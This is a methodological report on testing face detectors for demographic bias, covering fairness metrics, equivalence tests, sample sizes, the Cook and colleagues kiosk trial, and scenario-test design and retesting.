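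It should also fix the boundaries between groups before the test. In *TrustSkin*, Cabanas, Pedro and Mery (2025) ran one emotion classifier on one set of photographs and grouped the faces by skin tone in two ways. The classifier's "surprised" labels for dark-skinned faces were right 83% of the time when ITA defined the group and 12% of the time when lightness and hue did. They prefer lightness and hue, but that method put only 52 of 2,864 test photographs in the dark group, spread over eight emotions, which is too few to show which method is better.

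### Skin tone or ethnicity

WIDER-FAIR labels faces by perceived ethnicity, partly because ethnicity is closer than skin tone to what discrimination law protects, although skin tone is closer to what the camera records. Moussi and colleagues had one person label every face as Asian, Black, Indian or White, and they removed the whole photograph if any face in it was unclear or belonged to another group. They then used a recognition model to check that faces with the same label were similar. This check supports the view that the labels are consistent, but it can't show how the people would describe themselves. A test on these photographs also leaves out anyone whose ethnicity the annotator found hard to guess.

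Firms also have an engineering reason to record ethnicity. A detector responds to a face's brightness, its shape and its outline against the hair. A firm that recorded only skin tone could mistake a problem with unfamiliar features for a problem with exposure, and one that recorded only ethnicity could make the opposite mistake. Skin tone and ethnicity are hard to separate in an ordinary sample. Among the volunteers of Howard and colleagues, a single cut-off in measured lightness would have distinguished Black from White people with an error rate of about 10%. A firm that wants to know which one affects detection therefore has to recruit people whose skin tone is less typical of their ethnicity, such as Black people with lighter skin and people of other ethnicities with dark skin.

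### Combined groups and the subject's record

Some faults affect only people who belong to several groups at once. Suppose a detector misses 12% of darker-skinned women over 60 and 3% of all other darker-skinned people. If these women are a tenth of the darker-skinned test subjects, the miss rate for darker skin as a whole is 3.9%, which looks only slightly worse than 3%. Separate averages for women and for older people would also understate the problem. Testing on WIDER-FAIR could not reveal it either, because the dataset's labels cover ethnicity and sex but not age.

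Three bands of skin tone, three of age and two sexes make 18 groups, and every further division leaves fewer people in each. Before testing, a firm should therefore choose the combinations it has reason to worry about. If it searches all of them afterwards, it will probably find a small group on which the detector did badly by chance.

The following record would let a firm form any of these groups later. Staff should fill in the personal details before the subject faces the camera, so that anyone the detector misses still counts in the right group.

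| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Race or ethnicity | The subject's own answer, with more than one choice allowed |
| Age and gender | The subject's own answer, with age in years |
| Skin colour | L*, a* and b* from a colorimeter, averaged over both cheeks on the day of the test, with the make of the device |
| Skin tone by eye | A Monk rating, for comparison with public datasets; ten raters from five regions if there is no colorimeter |
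| Appearance | Glasses, headwear, facial hair, make-up and whether hair is visible |
| Photograph | Camera, lighting level, background and the lightness of the face in the image |
| Result | Every attempt, including those in which the detector found no face |

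## What gap counts as a failure, and how many people it takes to find it

Once every test subject has a group and a result, the firm can calculate each group's miss rate. It then has to choose how to express the gap between the groups, how large a gap it will accept, and how many people to test before it trusts the measured gap.

### Ways to express a gap

ISO/IEC 19795-10 (ISO, 2024) is the international standard for measuring how biometric systems perform on different groups. In one of its examples, a system fails on 5% of one group and 25% of another, which is a difference of 20 percentage points or a ratio of 5. For more than two groups, the standard offers two other measures. One is the worst group's error rate divided by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. The other is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It equals half the average difference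 between pairs of groups' rates, divided by the average rate. Moussi and colleagues, who tested a face detector, instead used the standard deviation of recall across groups, which measures how far the groups' recall typically lies from the average.

The table applies these measures to two invented detectors, each tested on four bands of skin tone.

| | Product A | Product B | Better product |
|---|---|---|---|
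| Miss rate, lightest band | 1% | 4% | A |
| Miss rate, second band | 1% | 4% | A |
| Miss rate, third band | 1% | 8.5% | A |
| Miss rate, darkest band | 6% | 8.5% | A |
| Largest difference | 5 points | 4.5 points | B |
| Largest ratio | 6 | 2.1 | B |
| Worst rate / geometric mean | 3.8 | 1.5 | B |
| Gini coefficient | 0.56 | 0.24 | B |
| Standard deviation | 2.2 points | 2.3 points | A |
| Worst group's miss rate | 6% | 8.5% | A |

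Product B misses more people than Product A in every band but scores better on four of the six measures. The ratio, the comparison with the geometric mean and the Gini coefficient all express the gap relative to the general level of error, so a product can score well on them by having a high error rate for everyone. A detector that never finds a face would count as very fair, because it would miss 100% of people in every group. *Fairness, Demographic Differentials, and ISO 19795-10 Updates* (Vemury and Howard, 2022) gives a similar example for face recognition, in which an algorithm that declares every pair of faces a match would count as very fair because its false match rate is 100% in every group.

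These measures have other weaknesses. A ratio is undefined if the best-served group has no misses, which is common in small tests. A ratio of 3 may mean only that one group had three misses and the other had one. The largest difference depends only on the best-served and worst-served groups, not on those in between. The standard deviation shrinks when a tester adds well-served groups. If Product A had ten bands instead of four, with nine at 1% and the darkest still at 6%, its standard deviation would fall from 2.2 points to 1.5, although it would miss people with the darkest skin just as often.

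Vemury and Howard recommend discarding any product that another beats on both accuracy and fairness. That reduced a list of 127 recognition algorithms to nine. But if the Gini coefficient is the measure of fairness, this method would discard neither product in the table, because A is more accurate and B is "fairer". A buyer would still have to look at the individual miss rates to notice that B is worse for everyone.

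Certifiers of face recognition have the same difficulty. Sanon's October article, *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (2026), describes research by the testing company Fime and academic partners which found that no single metric can reliably assess demographic bias. *When fairness metrics disagree*, Fime's summary of a paper on the problem, describes a comparison of 19 metrics that can lead to different conclusions. The right metric depends on the type of bias the tester is looking for. This work concerns recognition, where many metrics combine the rates of false matches and false non-matches, which can differ enormously. It does not show how often metrics would disagree about real face detectors, but the invented products show that they can disagree even when misses are the only error.

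Monnier, George and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond base metric* that different ways of combining many groups' results into one score can produce conflicting verdicts, and they argue that testers should justify their choice. For a face detector, the best choice is probably to limit both the worst group's miss rate and the largest difference between groups' miss rates. A firm can't meet the first limit by levelling down, which means making the detector worse for other groups. The second limit is easy for users to understand, since a gap of 5 percentage points means five more missed people in every hundred. The firm should still publish every group's miss rate so that readers can calculate any other measure they prefer.

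### Setting the pass mark before the test

ISO/IEC 19795-10 leaves the acceptable gap to regulators and buyers, and what the law accepts is a separate question. A firm can start from what happens when the detector misses a face. If 1,000 darker-skinned travellers use a passport gate each day, a gap of one percentage point means ten more of them go to a staffed desk than if the gate missed them at the same rate as lighter-skinned travellers. The firm might accept a larger gap in a camera that only has to focus, because the user can take the picture again.

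It should decide this before it sees any results. Otherwise it could test Product B, notice that the ratio looks good, and report the gap as 2.1 without mentioning the 8.5%. It could also move the limit from 4 points to 5 after measuring 4.5.

ISO therefore requires a written test plan. The tester must state in advance:

- the groups, and how staff will determine who belongs to each
- the error rates and the measures of the gap
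- the size of gap that matters
- the target sample size
- the accepted risk of reporting a gap that does not exist (a type I error) and of overlooking one that does (a type II error)

The standard also advises against using the test photograph to determine a person's group, because a fault such as lens distortion could then affect both the label and the result. The tester must report any differences between the test conditions and the intended conditions of use.

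The plan should also fix the detection threshold. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) reports that the standard recommends one threshold for all groups, and warns that using a separate threshold for each group makes a system look fairer than it is.

ISO wrote the standard for systems that enrol and recognize people. It covers failures to acquire and transaction times, so it applies to the face detector inside a passport kiosk. It excludes software that estimates gender, age or emotion. A firm that sells such software, or a detector that only focuses a camera, can't claim to conform to it but can still follow its planning rules. Those rules may change, since a revision began in January 2025, according to *ISO/IEC AWI 19795-10*, the project page of the German standards body DIN.

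A result close to the pass mark deserves little trust, even when the firm has followed the plan. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) examined whether a computer's numerical settings changed the fairness verdicts on the models it ran. In one comparison, where the pass mark was a gap of 0.05, 17 verdicts had a confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the result) that contained the pass mark. Six of those changed, compared with none of the 43 whose interval excluded it. These models were not face detectors, and many of the verdicts came from the same records, but the finding probably applies to face detectors too. If the limit is 1 point, a detector with a measured gap of 0.9 points has not clearly passed.

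### Why "no significant difference" does not show equality

Suppose a firm tests 100 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people, and the detector misses one lighter-skinned person and five darker-skinned people. If the true miss rates were equal, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. The usual cut-off for statistical significance is one in twenty, so the firm could truthfully report "no significant difference". But the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −0.7 to 8.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible both with equal accuracy and with a detector that misses nearly nine more people in every hundred among darker-skinned people than among lighter-skinned people.

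This kind of test rewards the firm for testing few people, and a very large test can fail a product over a very small gap. With 200,000 people in each group, miss rates of 1.0% and 1.1% would differ by a statistically significant amount, although the gap affects only one person in a thousand. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) makes both objections and recommends an equivalence test instead. The tester starts by assuming that the gap is at least as large as the tolerance, and the product passes only if the data show otherwise. This puts the burden of proof on the firm, and testing more people makes a fair product more likely to pass.

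In practice, the tester calculates a confidence interval for the gap and checks whether all of it lies within the tolerance:

interval = (p₁ − p₂) ± z × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people. The value of z depends on the confidence required: 1.645 for the 90% interval that is usual in equivalence tests, and 2.576 for 99%. Let the tolerance be 1 point in either direction:

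- 5 misses among 500 people in each group: 0 ± 1.04 points, which does not pass
- 10 misses among 1,000 people in each group: 0 ± 0.73 points, which passes

In both tests, the measured rate is 1% for each group and the measured gap is zero, but only the larger test rules out a gap of a full percentage point. Even with 1,000 people per group, a fair detector can fail because a small gap appears by chance. To have an 80% chance of passing when both true rates are 1%, the firm needs about 1,700 people per group.

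*DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) applied the method to a detector that works on speech, with a tolerance of 2 points and 99% confidence. Whether 2 points is strict depends on the error rates. A face detector that missed 0.5% of lighter-skinned people and 2.2% of darker-skinned people could pass a large enough test with that tolerance, despite missing darker-skinned people more than four times as often. This is another reason to limit the worst group's miss rate too.

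An equivalence test can also be inconclusive. If the interval lies wholly outside the tolerance, the firm has found a gap that is too large. If it lies only partly outside, as in the test of 500 people per group, the firm has not tested enough people to know whether the gap is within the tolerance, and it should not release the product based on that result.

### How many people a test needs

If a detector's miss rate is p, the chance that it finds all of n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a miss rate of 1% and 299 people, that chance is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. So if the detector finds everyone in a test of about 300 people, the firm can state with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. In general, if the detector misses no one in a test of n people, the firm can say with the same confidence that the miss rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The FIDO Alliance's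 *Biometrics Requirements v4.0.1* (2024), the rules of an industry certification scheme, includes procedures based on this rule but makes comparing demographic groups optional.

Google's results for BlazeFace are based on 100 photographs per group. By the same reasoning, the true miss rate could be as high as 3% in the group with no misses and about 6% in the group with two.

A firm that tests exactly 300 people per group also takes a risk, because a single miss raises the upper limit on the miss rate to about 1.6%. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, would have no misses among 300 people only 22% of the time. The firm should therefore plan a sample large enough to allow for some misses. One miss among about 475 people supports a claim of "below 1%", as do two among about 630.

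Comparing two groups takes many more people. The standard formula for the number in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning that it will find a real gap of this size four times in five. For miss rates of 1% and 2%:

- top line: 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) = 0.2316
- bottom line: 0.01² = 0.0001
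- n = 0.2316 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 people in each group

The same formula gives very different numbers for other pairs of rates.

| True miss rates | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 5% and 6% | 8,150 |
| 1% and 1.5% | 7,750 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% and 5% | 280 |
| 0.5% and 8% | 110 |

A tester with a fixed budget can instead calculate the smallest gap the test could find. With 300 people per group and a miss rate of 1% in the better-served group, that gap is about 3.8 percentage points. *KAISEN* (2026) applies this kind of calculation to models that predict medical risks. Half of its 78 patient groups had about 300 people or fewer, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30.

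The firm may need to recruit more people than the formula suggests. If darker-skinned people make up 10% of volunteers and the firm sets no quotas, it would have to recruit about 23,000 people to get 2,300 darker-skinned volunteers. It could reach the same 80% power with about 16,000 people, because the extra precision from the larger group partly makes up for the shortage in the smaller one. With quotas, 4,600 would be enough. The firm needs the extra recruits because it takes volunteers as they come, not because of how cameras or detectors respond to dark skin. In a city where most people have dark skin, it would have the same trouble finding enough lighter-skinned volunteers.

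### Whether the worse-served group needs more testing

People often say that darker skin needs more testing. There is an exact sense in which this is true of any group that a detector serves badly, whatever its skin tone. To measure a miss rate p to within E either way, with 95% confidence, the firm needs:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²

Suppose a developer wants to measure each group's miss rate to within half a percentage point. If the detector misses 0.5% of lighter-skinned people and 8% of darker-skinned people, the sample-size formula gives about 765 lighter-skinned people and about 11,300 darker-skinned people, nearly 15 times as many. The darker-skinned sample must be larger because the number of misses varies more from sample to sample at a miss rate of 8% than at 0.5%.

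But few firms need to know a high miss rate so precisely. A firm that wanted to estimate each group's miss rate to within a quarter of its value would need to test about 710 darker-skinned people (for a rate of 8%, give or take 2 points) and 12,200 lighter-skinned people (for a rate of 0.5%, give or take an eighth of a point). The lighter-skinned group would then need more testing, because its misses are rarer and the firm has to see enough of them to estimate the rate.

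A release decision requires knowing only whether a group's miss rate is above the limit, and a very high rate can be detected with few people. If the limit is 2%, six misses among 100 people are enough to conclude that the detector exceeds it. A detector with a true miss rate of 8% will produce at least six misses in about four out of five such tests. At the worse kiosk in their trial, Cook and colleagues estimated that the chance of failure rose from 0.28% for the volunteers with the lightest skin to 24.34% for those with the darkest, with other factors held constant. By the two-group formula, detecting a gap that wide would take only about 25 people at each end of the scale, or somewhat more, since the formula is rough for such small numbers.

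A test can find a serious fault with few people, but confirming that a repair worked takes many more. Once the detector misses only about 1% of each group, the firm needs the hundreds or thousands of people in the earlier calculations, in both groups, to show that the gap has closed.

### Repeated photographs of the same person

Photographs are cheaper than volunteers, so a firm may be tempted to take many of each person. But if a detector misses someone once, it will probably miss the same person again, and the second miss adds less information than a miss of somebody new. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of photographs by the design effect:

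design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of photographs per person and r is the correlation between results for the same person. r is 0 if one result has no bearing on the next, and 1 if the detector either always finds a person or always misses them. With five photographs each of 600 people and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The 3,000 photographs therefore give an estimate only as precise as 1,000 photographs of different people would.

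Taking more photographs of each person soon adds little. Twenty of each person would make 12,000 photographs, but they would give only as much information as about 1,140 photographs of different people. The limit for these 600 people is 1,200, however many photographs the firm takes. The firm can't know the correlation in advance, but it can estimate it from a small pilot. Varying the lighting and pose between photographs will usually lower it.

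The same calculation applies to public datasets. Dooley and colleagues used 21,444 video frames of 3,011 actors. If the correlation between frames of the same actor were 0.5, those frames would give as much information as one frame each from about 5,300 people.

Minimum group sizes should also be counted in people. In *Same Model, Different People*, a group had to have at least 30 positive cases before its error rates counted. One group in a set of hospital data qualified with 31, but these came from only 24 patients. A firm that required 30 people would have had to leave that group out or recruit more people for it.

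### Many combined groups

Testing 2,300 people in each of the 18 groups formed from three bands of skin tone, three of age and two sexes would take more than 41,000 recruits. A smaller sample can work because each volunteer counts in several comparisons. With 6,900 people spread evenly over the 18 groups, each band of skin tone has 2,300, enough to tell a miss rate of 1% from one of 2%. Each of the 18 groups has about 383 people, so if the detector missed no one in a group, the firm could be 95% confident that the group's miss rate was below 0.8%. The firm could not compare these groups precisely, but it would notice one with a miss rate of 8%.

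Testing many groups also makes false alarms more likely. If a detector is equally accurate for everyone and the firm runs 18 independent comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 60%. The firm can guard against this by dividing the 5% risk among the 18 comparisons, but it then needs about 4,300 people per group, instead of 2,300, to tell a 1% error rate from a 2% one.

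If every group must pass an equivalence test, adding groups makes a good detector more likely to fail by chance. It doesn't help a bad detector pass, because that detector must still pass in the group it serves badly. If a good detector has an 80% chance of passing in each of 18 groups, and the results are independent, it will pass in all of them less than 2% of the time. To improve those odds, the firm has to test more people per group or name fewer groups in its plan.

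Some groups will be too small for any test. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how bad a group's results must be, given its size, to count as evidence of bias. Suppose a detector misses 10% of all users. In a group of five, two misses (40%) could easily be chance, and it would take at least three to be significant at the 5% level. In a simulation, the method in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) confirmed a planted gap of 15 points in about 9% of runs when the group had five members, and in about 95% when it had 120.

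The paper recommends calling such a group "unresolved" rather than a pass, and publishing its size and raw error rate. The firm can then recruit more people, merge the group with a similar one, or look for other evidence, such as how the system reaches its decisions. Merging may hide a fault that affects only the smaller group. If the firm already suspects a problem, recruiting another hundred people is usually the better choice, because a gap large enough to matter to such a small group will probably be large enough to find.

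## Testing the whole system under the conditions of use

A test with thousands of people gives a precise miss rate, but only for photographs like the ones in the test. The product's own camera, lighting and instructions may produce quite different photographs. Cook and colleagues found a serious fault in a travel kiosk by having volunteers use it as travellers would. The type of detector it used missed almost nobody in carefully controlled photographs of the same volunteers.

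### Technology, scenario and operational tests

ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021) distinguishes three types of test. A technology test runs one or more algorithms on a collection of samples, which for a face detector means stored photographs. In a scenario test, recruited people use the complete system in a prototype or a simulation of the real application. An operational test measures the system where it is used, with its actual users.

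| | Technology test | Scenario test | Operational test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tester runs | The detector alone | Camera, software and instructions together | The installed product |
| People | Whoever is in the photographs | Recruited volunteers | Real users |
| What it can reveal | Which detector does better on identical photographs | Faults in any part of the system, and who they affect | Problems that nobody thought to simulate |
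| What it can't reveal | Faults in the camera or in how people use it | Effects of conditions that the tester left out | In most cases, which groups the system fails and why |

Technology tests are the cheapest way to compare detectors, because testers can run every detector on the same photographs and repeat the test at any time. The comparison of MTCNN and RetinaFace on FHIBE was a test of this type. But these tests may overstate a product's accuracy, because, as Cook and colleagues warn, developers have probably trained some detectors on the same public photographs used to test them. Photographs that the product itself has collected are even less suitable, because they leave out the people it failed to photograph.

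Before release, a firm can run an operational test only as a pilot. A pilot exposes the product to real sunlight, crowds and hurried users, but the results are hard to interpret. According to the operational testing part of ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2012), testers in live use generally don't know the correct outcome for each person. When a gate refuses someone, the person may be an impostor, or the gate may have jammed. Operators also tend to have little information about users' race or skin tone, partly for privacy reasons, so their records may not show a gap between groups.

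A scenario test requires a test site and volunteers, but the tester knows who each person is and can control the conditions. It also covers the taking of the photograph, when most errors seem to arise. The US Department of Homeland Security runs scenario tests called Biometric Technology Rallies. In the 2021 rally, 601 people tried 50 combinations of five camera systems and ten recognition algorithms. Biometric Update reported that one error in four arose in matching and the rest arose when the system took the photograph. The camera was also the major source of error in the 2022 rally, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DHS announces results of 2022 Biometric Technology Rally*. A face detector may have caused some of the errors that these reports attribute to the camera, because a system that photographs people automatically has to find their faces first.

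### The trial of two kiosks

Cook and colleagues tested whether the two kiosks, which they call System A and System B, were ready for wide deployment. Both were already in limited use. Each kiosk had to take one acceptable photograph of each person. The 624 volunteers knew that the kiosks were for identifying large numbers of travellers quickly, but not how they worked. Each volunteer stood on a floor marker and followed the kiosk's instructions. System A ran by itself, while System B had an operator who started the capture and told the person when it was over.

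The System A kiosk had 2 failures to acquire (0.32%), and the System B kiosk had 44 (7.05%). Only one person failed at both. Everyone used System A first, so practice or impatience could have affected the results at System B, but neither would easily explain a twentyfold difference.

System B's failures were concentrated in some groups.

| Factor | Highest failure rate | Lowest failure rate |
|---|---|---|
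| Skin lightness (L*) | 17.74% (21.1 to 33.4, the darkest band) | 0% (53.7 to 55.2) |
| Head covering | 24.05% (with) | 4.59% (without) |
| Glasses | 15.38% (with) | 3.26% (without) |
| Age | 11.31% (over 60) | 4.40% (31 to 45) |
| Race | 9.40% (Black) | 4.02% (White) |
| Sex | 9.59% (men) | 4.82% (women) |

The paper's counts for glasses and head coverings appear to be swapped. The rates add up to 44 failures only if 195 people wore glasses and 79 wore head coverings.

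These factors overlap. Older people wear glasses more often, for example, so a high failure rate among them could be due to the glasses. To separate the effects, Cook and colleagues fitted a logistic model, which estimates the chance of failure from several factors at once. They started with seven factors and kept the four that clearly improved the fit: skin lightness, head covering, glasses and age. For someone of average age with no glasses or head covering, the estimated chance of failure was 8.03% for the darkest skin in the sample and 0.45% for the lightest.

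The 8.03% is lower than the 17.74% in the table because many of the people in the darkest band wore glasses, had covered heads or were older. An airport that lets travellers keep their glasses on should expect a figure closer to 17.74%. The model's estimate is also imprecise because it rests on only 44 failures. Its standard error of about 4 points implies a 95% confidence interval of very roughly 3% to 20%. To detect a gap of this size four times in five, a firm would need to test about 110 people at each end of the skin-tone range.

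The finding that lightness predicts failure better than race comes from this model, which kept lightness and dropped race. But the researchers' method of choosing factors made race harder to keep. It applied a penalty of ln(624), or about 6.4, for each extra number the model had to estimate. Lightness needs one number, while race, which they divided into Black, White and other, needs two, so race had to improve the fit by twice as much. The result favours lightness but doesn't show that race has no separate effect, for example through the shape of the face.

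### Three detectors on the same photographs

System B found faces with Haar cascades, an older method that looks for fixed patterns of light and dark. The cascades came from OpenCV, a free software library whose Python version gets more than half a million downloads a day. The researchers suspected that this detector was largely to blame. To check, they used two sets of photographs of the volunteers to test three free detectors: OpenCV's Haar cascade for frontal faces, the standard detector from another library, Dlib, and a small neural network.

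One set consisted of the 622 photographs that System A had acquired. The other consisted of enrolment photographs, which staff had taken of all 624 volunteers before the trial. In these, the volunteers faced the camera with a neutral expression against a grey background, without glasses or head coverings. The table shows the share of photographs in which each detector missed the face.

| Detector | Enrolment photographs | System A's photographs |
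|---|---|---|
| OpenCV Haar cascade | 0.32% | 8.36% |
| Dlib | 0% | 4.02% |
| Neural network | 0% | 0% |

The Haar cascade missed about 52 faces in System A's photographs, and the neural network found all of them, so the photographs contained enough information to detect every face, including the darkest. Cook and colleagues didn't use System B's photographs because the people it had failed would have been under-represented in them.

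The Haar cascade's misses also followed much the same pattern as the failures at System B, with darker skin, glasses and head coverings all making a miss more likely. This is strong evidence that the detector caused much of the kiosk's problem, but the test didn't fully reproduce System B. The researchers left out its cascade for finding eyes, and the kiosk had a different camera and its own quality check. Age predicted failures at System B but not the Haar cascade's misses, so another part of the kiosk may have caused the higher failure rate among older people.

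Height had the largest effect on how often Dlib missed a face. With other factors held constant, its estimated chance of missing a face was 0.02% for the shortest volunteer and 22.80% for the tallest, compared with 0.32% for the lightest skin and 5.91% for the darkest. This might be because some of the trial's photographs did not show the person's whole head. An auditor who recorded only race and skin tone would have overlooked the effect of height.

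The neural network missed no faces in the 622 photographs, but its true miss rate could still be as high as about 0.5%. System A had already accepted all the photographs, so the set may lack the hardest ones. The researchers counted misses but not false detections, and they don't give the network's confidence threshold, so a low threshold may explain part of its success. The network dates from 2018 or earlier, so its score shows that even an old detector could find these faces, but it is little guide to the performance of detectors that a firm would choose today.

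### Where the figure of 24% comes from

The study's best-known failure rates, 24.34% for the darkest skin and 0.28% for the lightest, are a model's estimates for the Haar cascade on System A's photographs. That combination existed only in the researchers' analysis, so 24.34% is not a failure rate measured at any kiosk in the trial. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition systems based on older methods show high levels of bias* reported the numbers as the rates at which "the technology" failed to detect faces. This is an easy mistake to make because the paper's abstract doesn't specify which detector or photographs they refer to.

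The model first calculates a score, x, and then converts it into a probability:

x = −4.00 − 1.00 × lightness + 1.46 × head covering + 2.00 × glasses

chance of a miss = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Head covering and glasses each count as 1 if present and 0 if not. Lightness is in standard deviations from the average volunteer. The darkest person was 2.87 standard deviations below the average and the lightest was 1.89 above it. Without glasses or a head covering, the results are:

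- darkest person: x = −4.00 + 2.87 = −1.13, a 24% chance of a miss
- two standard deviations darker than average: x = −2.00, or 12%
- one standard deviation darker than average: x = −3.00, or 4.7%
- average: x = −4.00, or 1.8%
- lightest person: x = −4.00 − 1.89 = −5.89, or 0.28%

The estimate of 24% applies to the darkest volunteer, and the chance of a miss falls quickly as skin gets lighter. Few people in the sample had skin nearly that dark, so the estimate is uncertain, with a standard error of 8 percentage points and a 95% interval of roughly 12% to 43%.

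In the model, glasses raise x to 0.87 and the chance of a miss to 70% for the darkest person, but they raise the chance to only 2% for the lightest. The researchers didn't test whether the effect of glasses varies with skin tone. The model multiplies the odds of a miss by about 7 for anyone wearing glasses, so the 70% is an extrapolation. A firm that wants to know the real figure has to test its system on enough dark-skinned people with glasses.

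### Why earlier tests missed the fault

Cook and colleagues could not tell whether earlier tests had missed System B's fault because they used controlled photographs or because most of the test subjects were light-skinned. Their own results suggest that the photographs were enough to hide it. In the enrolment photographs, the Haar cascade missed only 2 of the 624 volunteers, the same diverse group that used the kiosks.

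Testing a mostly White group would probably still have shown the firm that something was wrong, though it would have understated the gap between groups. System B failed 4.02% of White volunteers and 9.40% of Black volunteers. If an earlier test had been run under the same conditions with a group that was 90% White and 10% Black, System B would have failed about 4.6% of them, which is still 14 times System A's rate.

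### Choosing the conditions

A firm planning its own scenario test should first write down where people will use the product, how far from the camera they will stand, what will be behind them and what they are likely to wear. It can then choose one normal condition as a reference and change one thing at a time; for a kiosk, six runs might be enough. ISO/IEC's *Scenario evaluation methodology for user interaction influence in biometric system performance* (2021) likewise compares a reference condition with target conditions.

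| Run | Light | Distance | Background | Glasses and head coverings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (reference) | Usual | Floor marker | Plain wall | As on arrival |
| 2 | Dimmest expected | Floor marker | Plain wall | As on arrival |
| 3 | Usual | Farthest allowed | Plain wall | As on arrival |
| 4 | Usual | Floor marker | Bright window | As on arrival |
| 5 | Usual | Floor marker | Plain wall | Off, if the person agrees |
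| 6 | Dimmest expected | Farthest allowed | Bright window | As on arrival |

Every volunteer should do all six runs, in random order so that practice doesn't favour the later ones. The firm then needs more time but no extra recruits. At one minute per run, 600 volunteers would take 60 hours. Staff should measure the light at the person's face and note its direction, because a lamp overhead and a lamp behind the camera can produce very different pictures at the same brightness.

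The firm should compare the runs within each skin-tone group. Suppose that dimming the light raises the miss rate from 1% to 2% for lighter-skinned people and from 2% to 9% for darker-skinned people. The gap between the groups grows from 1 point at the usual light level, where the product might pass, to 7 points in dim light. The firm would not find the wider gap from the reference run alone. Once it has found the gap, it could improve the lighting, replace the detector or restrict where customers may install the kiosk.

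Yevgeniy Sirotin, one of the kiosk researchers, concluded from a test with face masks that a change in conditions can make a fair system unfair. Volunteers went through commercial recognition systems wearing their own masks. Biometric Update reported that every system then did worse for Black people than for other groups, with larger gaps both in taking the photograph and in matching it.

The firm should test volunteers with their glasses and head coverings on, and again with them off. The reference run, with them on, shows what will happen if people use the kiosk as they are. Run 5, with them off, shows how much the firm would gain by asking people to remove them, although some will refuse, for example for religious reasons, and others will not notice the sign. If only a few dark-skinned volunteers arrive in glasses, the firm should recruit more who wear them.

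Volunteers should also be about as familiar with the product as its users will be. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) calls for people who have experience with the system and a chance to practise. That suits a phone that its owner unlocks many times a day, but it would overstate how well an airport kiosk works, since many travellers will be using it for the first time. The FIDO rules also don't necessarily require tests in surroundings that make the system reject more people, so a buyer who plans to use it in a dim hall should check which environment its certificate covers.

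### Recording every failed attempt

When a detector finds no face, the product's log may not show that anyone was there. Testers therefore need a separate record of who was present, such as a staff member's list of volunteers or a second camera's video of the whole session. They must reconcile the two records at the end of the day. If staff sent 600 people to the kiosk and its log contains 571, the other 29 count as failures until someone establishes otherwise.

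The FIDO Alliance requires laboratories to record all attempts, including failures to acquire, and to write down errors by hand if the software doesn't save them. Laboratories may exclude data only for reasons they set in advance. Without that rule, a tester could look at a missed face, decide the person had been standing badly and delete the result. People will also stand badly at airports, so the firm should count those misses.

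The firm should report failures on the first attempt as well as final failures. Suppose a kiosk allows three attempts. It misses 10% of darker-skinned people and 2% of lighter-skinned people on the first attempt, but only 1% and 0.5% after all three. The final rates differ by only half a percentage point, but darker-skinned people were five times as likely to have to try again while a queue waited behind them. For the same reason, the firm should record how long each person takes.

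Finally, two people should review the results without knowing each other's answers. Cook and colleagues' two reviewers checked the detectors' boxes and also recorded glasses and head coverings. They initially disagreed about the glasses and head coverings in less than 1% of the photographs. A higher rate would suggest that the definitions were unclear.

### Independent testing

A firm has an interest in passing its own test, so an outside laboratory should repeat at least the most important runs. For some products supplied purely as software, the FIDO Alliance gives the laboratory sole control of the product during the test and forbids the supplier from keeping the photographs. The supplier then can't tune its software to them, as companies could have done with the *Gender Shades* portraits. Developers still need photographs of failures to find the cause, but the firm should collect those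 in its own test rather than take the laboratory's.

An outside certificate may be weak evidence of how well a product works on darker skin. FIDO's optional comparison of groups requires at least 245 people, with 25% to 40% in each of three bands of the Monk scale. A product passes on skin tone if it wrongly rejects fewer than 6% of the people in each band. It could therefore pass while wrongly rejecting 5% of people in the darkest band and none in the lightest.

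NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which cover services that verify people's identities, are stricter. They require periodic independent tests that include demographic groups, an assessment under conditions much like those of real use, and public results. No group may do more than 25% worse than the whole population. If the overall false non-match rate is 0.6%, for example, the limit for each group is 0.75%.

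A scenario test is far too small to check a limit like that. By the two-group formula, distinguishing a rate of 0.6% from one of 0.75% would take about 47,000 people in each group, so in practice the tester needs a large collection of stored photographs. The false non-match rate also leaves out anyone whose face the detector never found. A firm should therefore also use a scenario test to apply the 25% limit to failures to acquire, since such a test can at least expose large gaps. For System B, the overall rate of 7.05% would give a limit of 8.8%, and the rate in the darkest band was twice that.

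### Retesting after updates

A test result applies only to the version tested, so the report should list the camera model, firmware, detector version, threshold and other settings. NIST recommends that services run internal tests whenever their supplier updates its algorithms, in addition to periodic independent tests.

If only the detector has changed, the firm can start by running the new version on the photographs it kept from the scenario test, provided the volunteers agreed to this. It should compare the results person by person. Even if the old and new versions each miss 10 of 1,000 people, the new one may find eight light-skinned people whom the old one missed and miss eight dark-skinned people whom the old one found. The stored photographs must include those from failed attempts, or the firm will test the new version only on faces that the old one could find.

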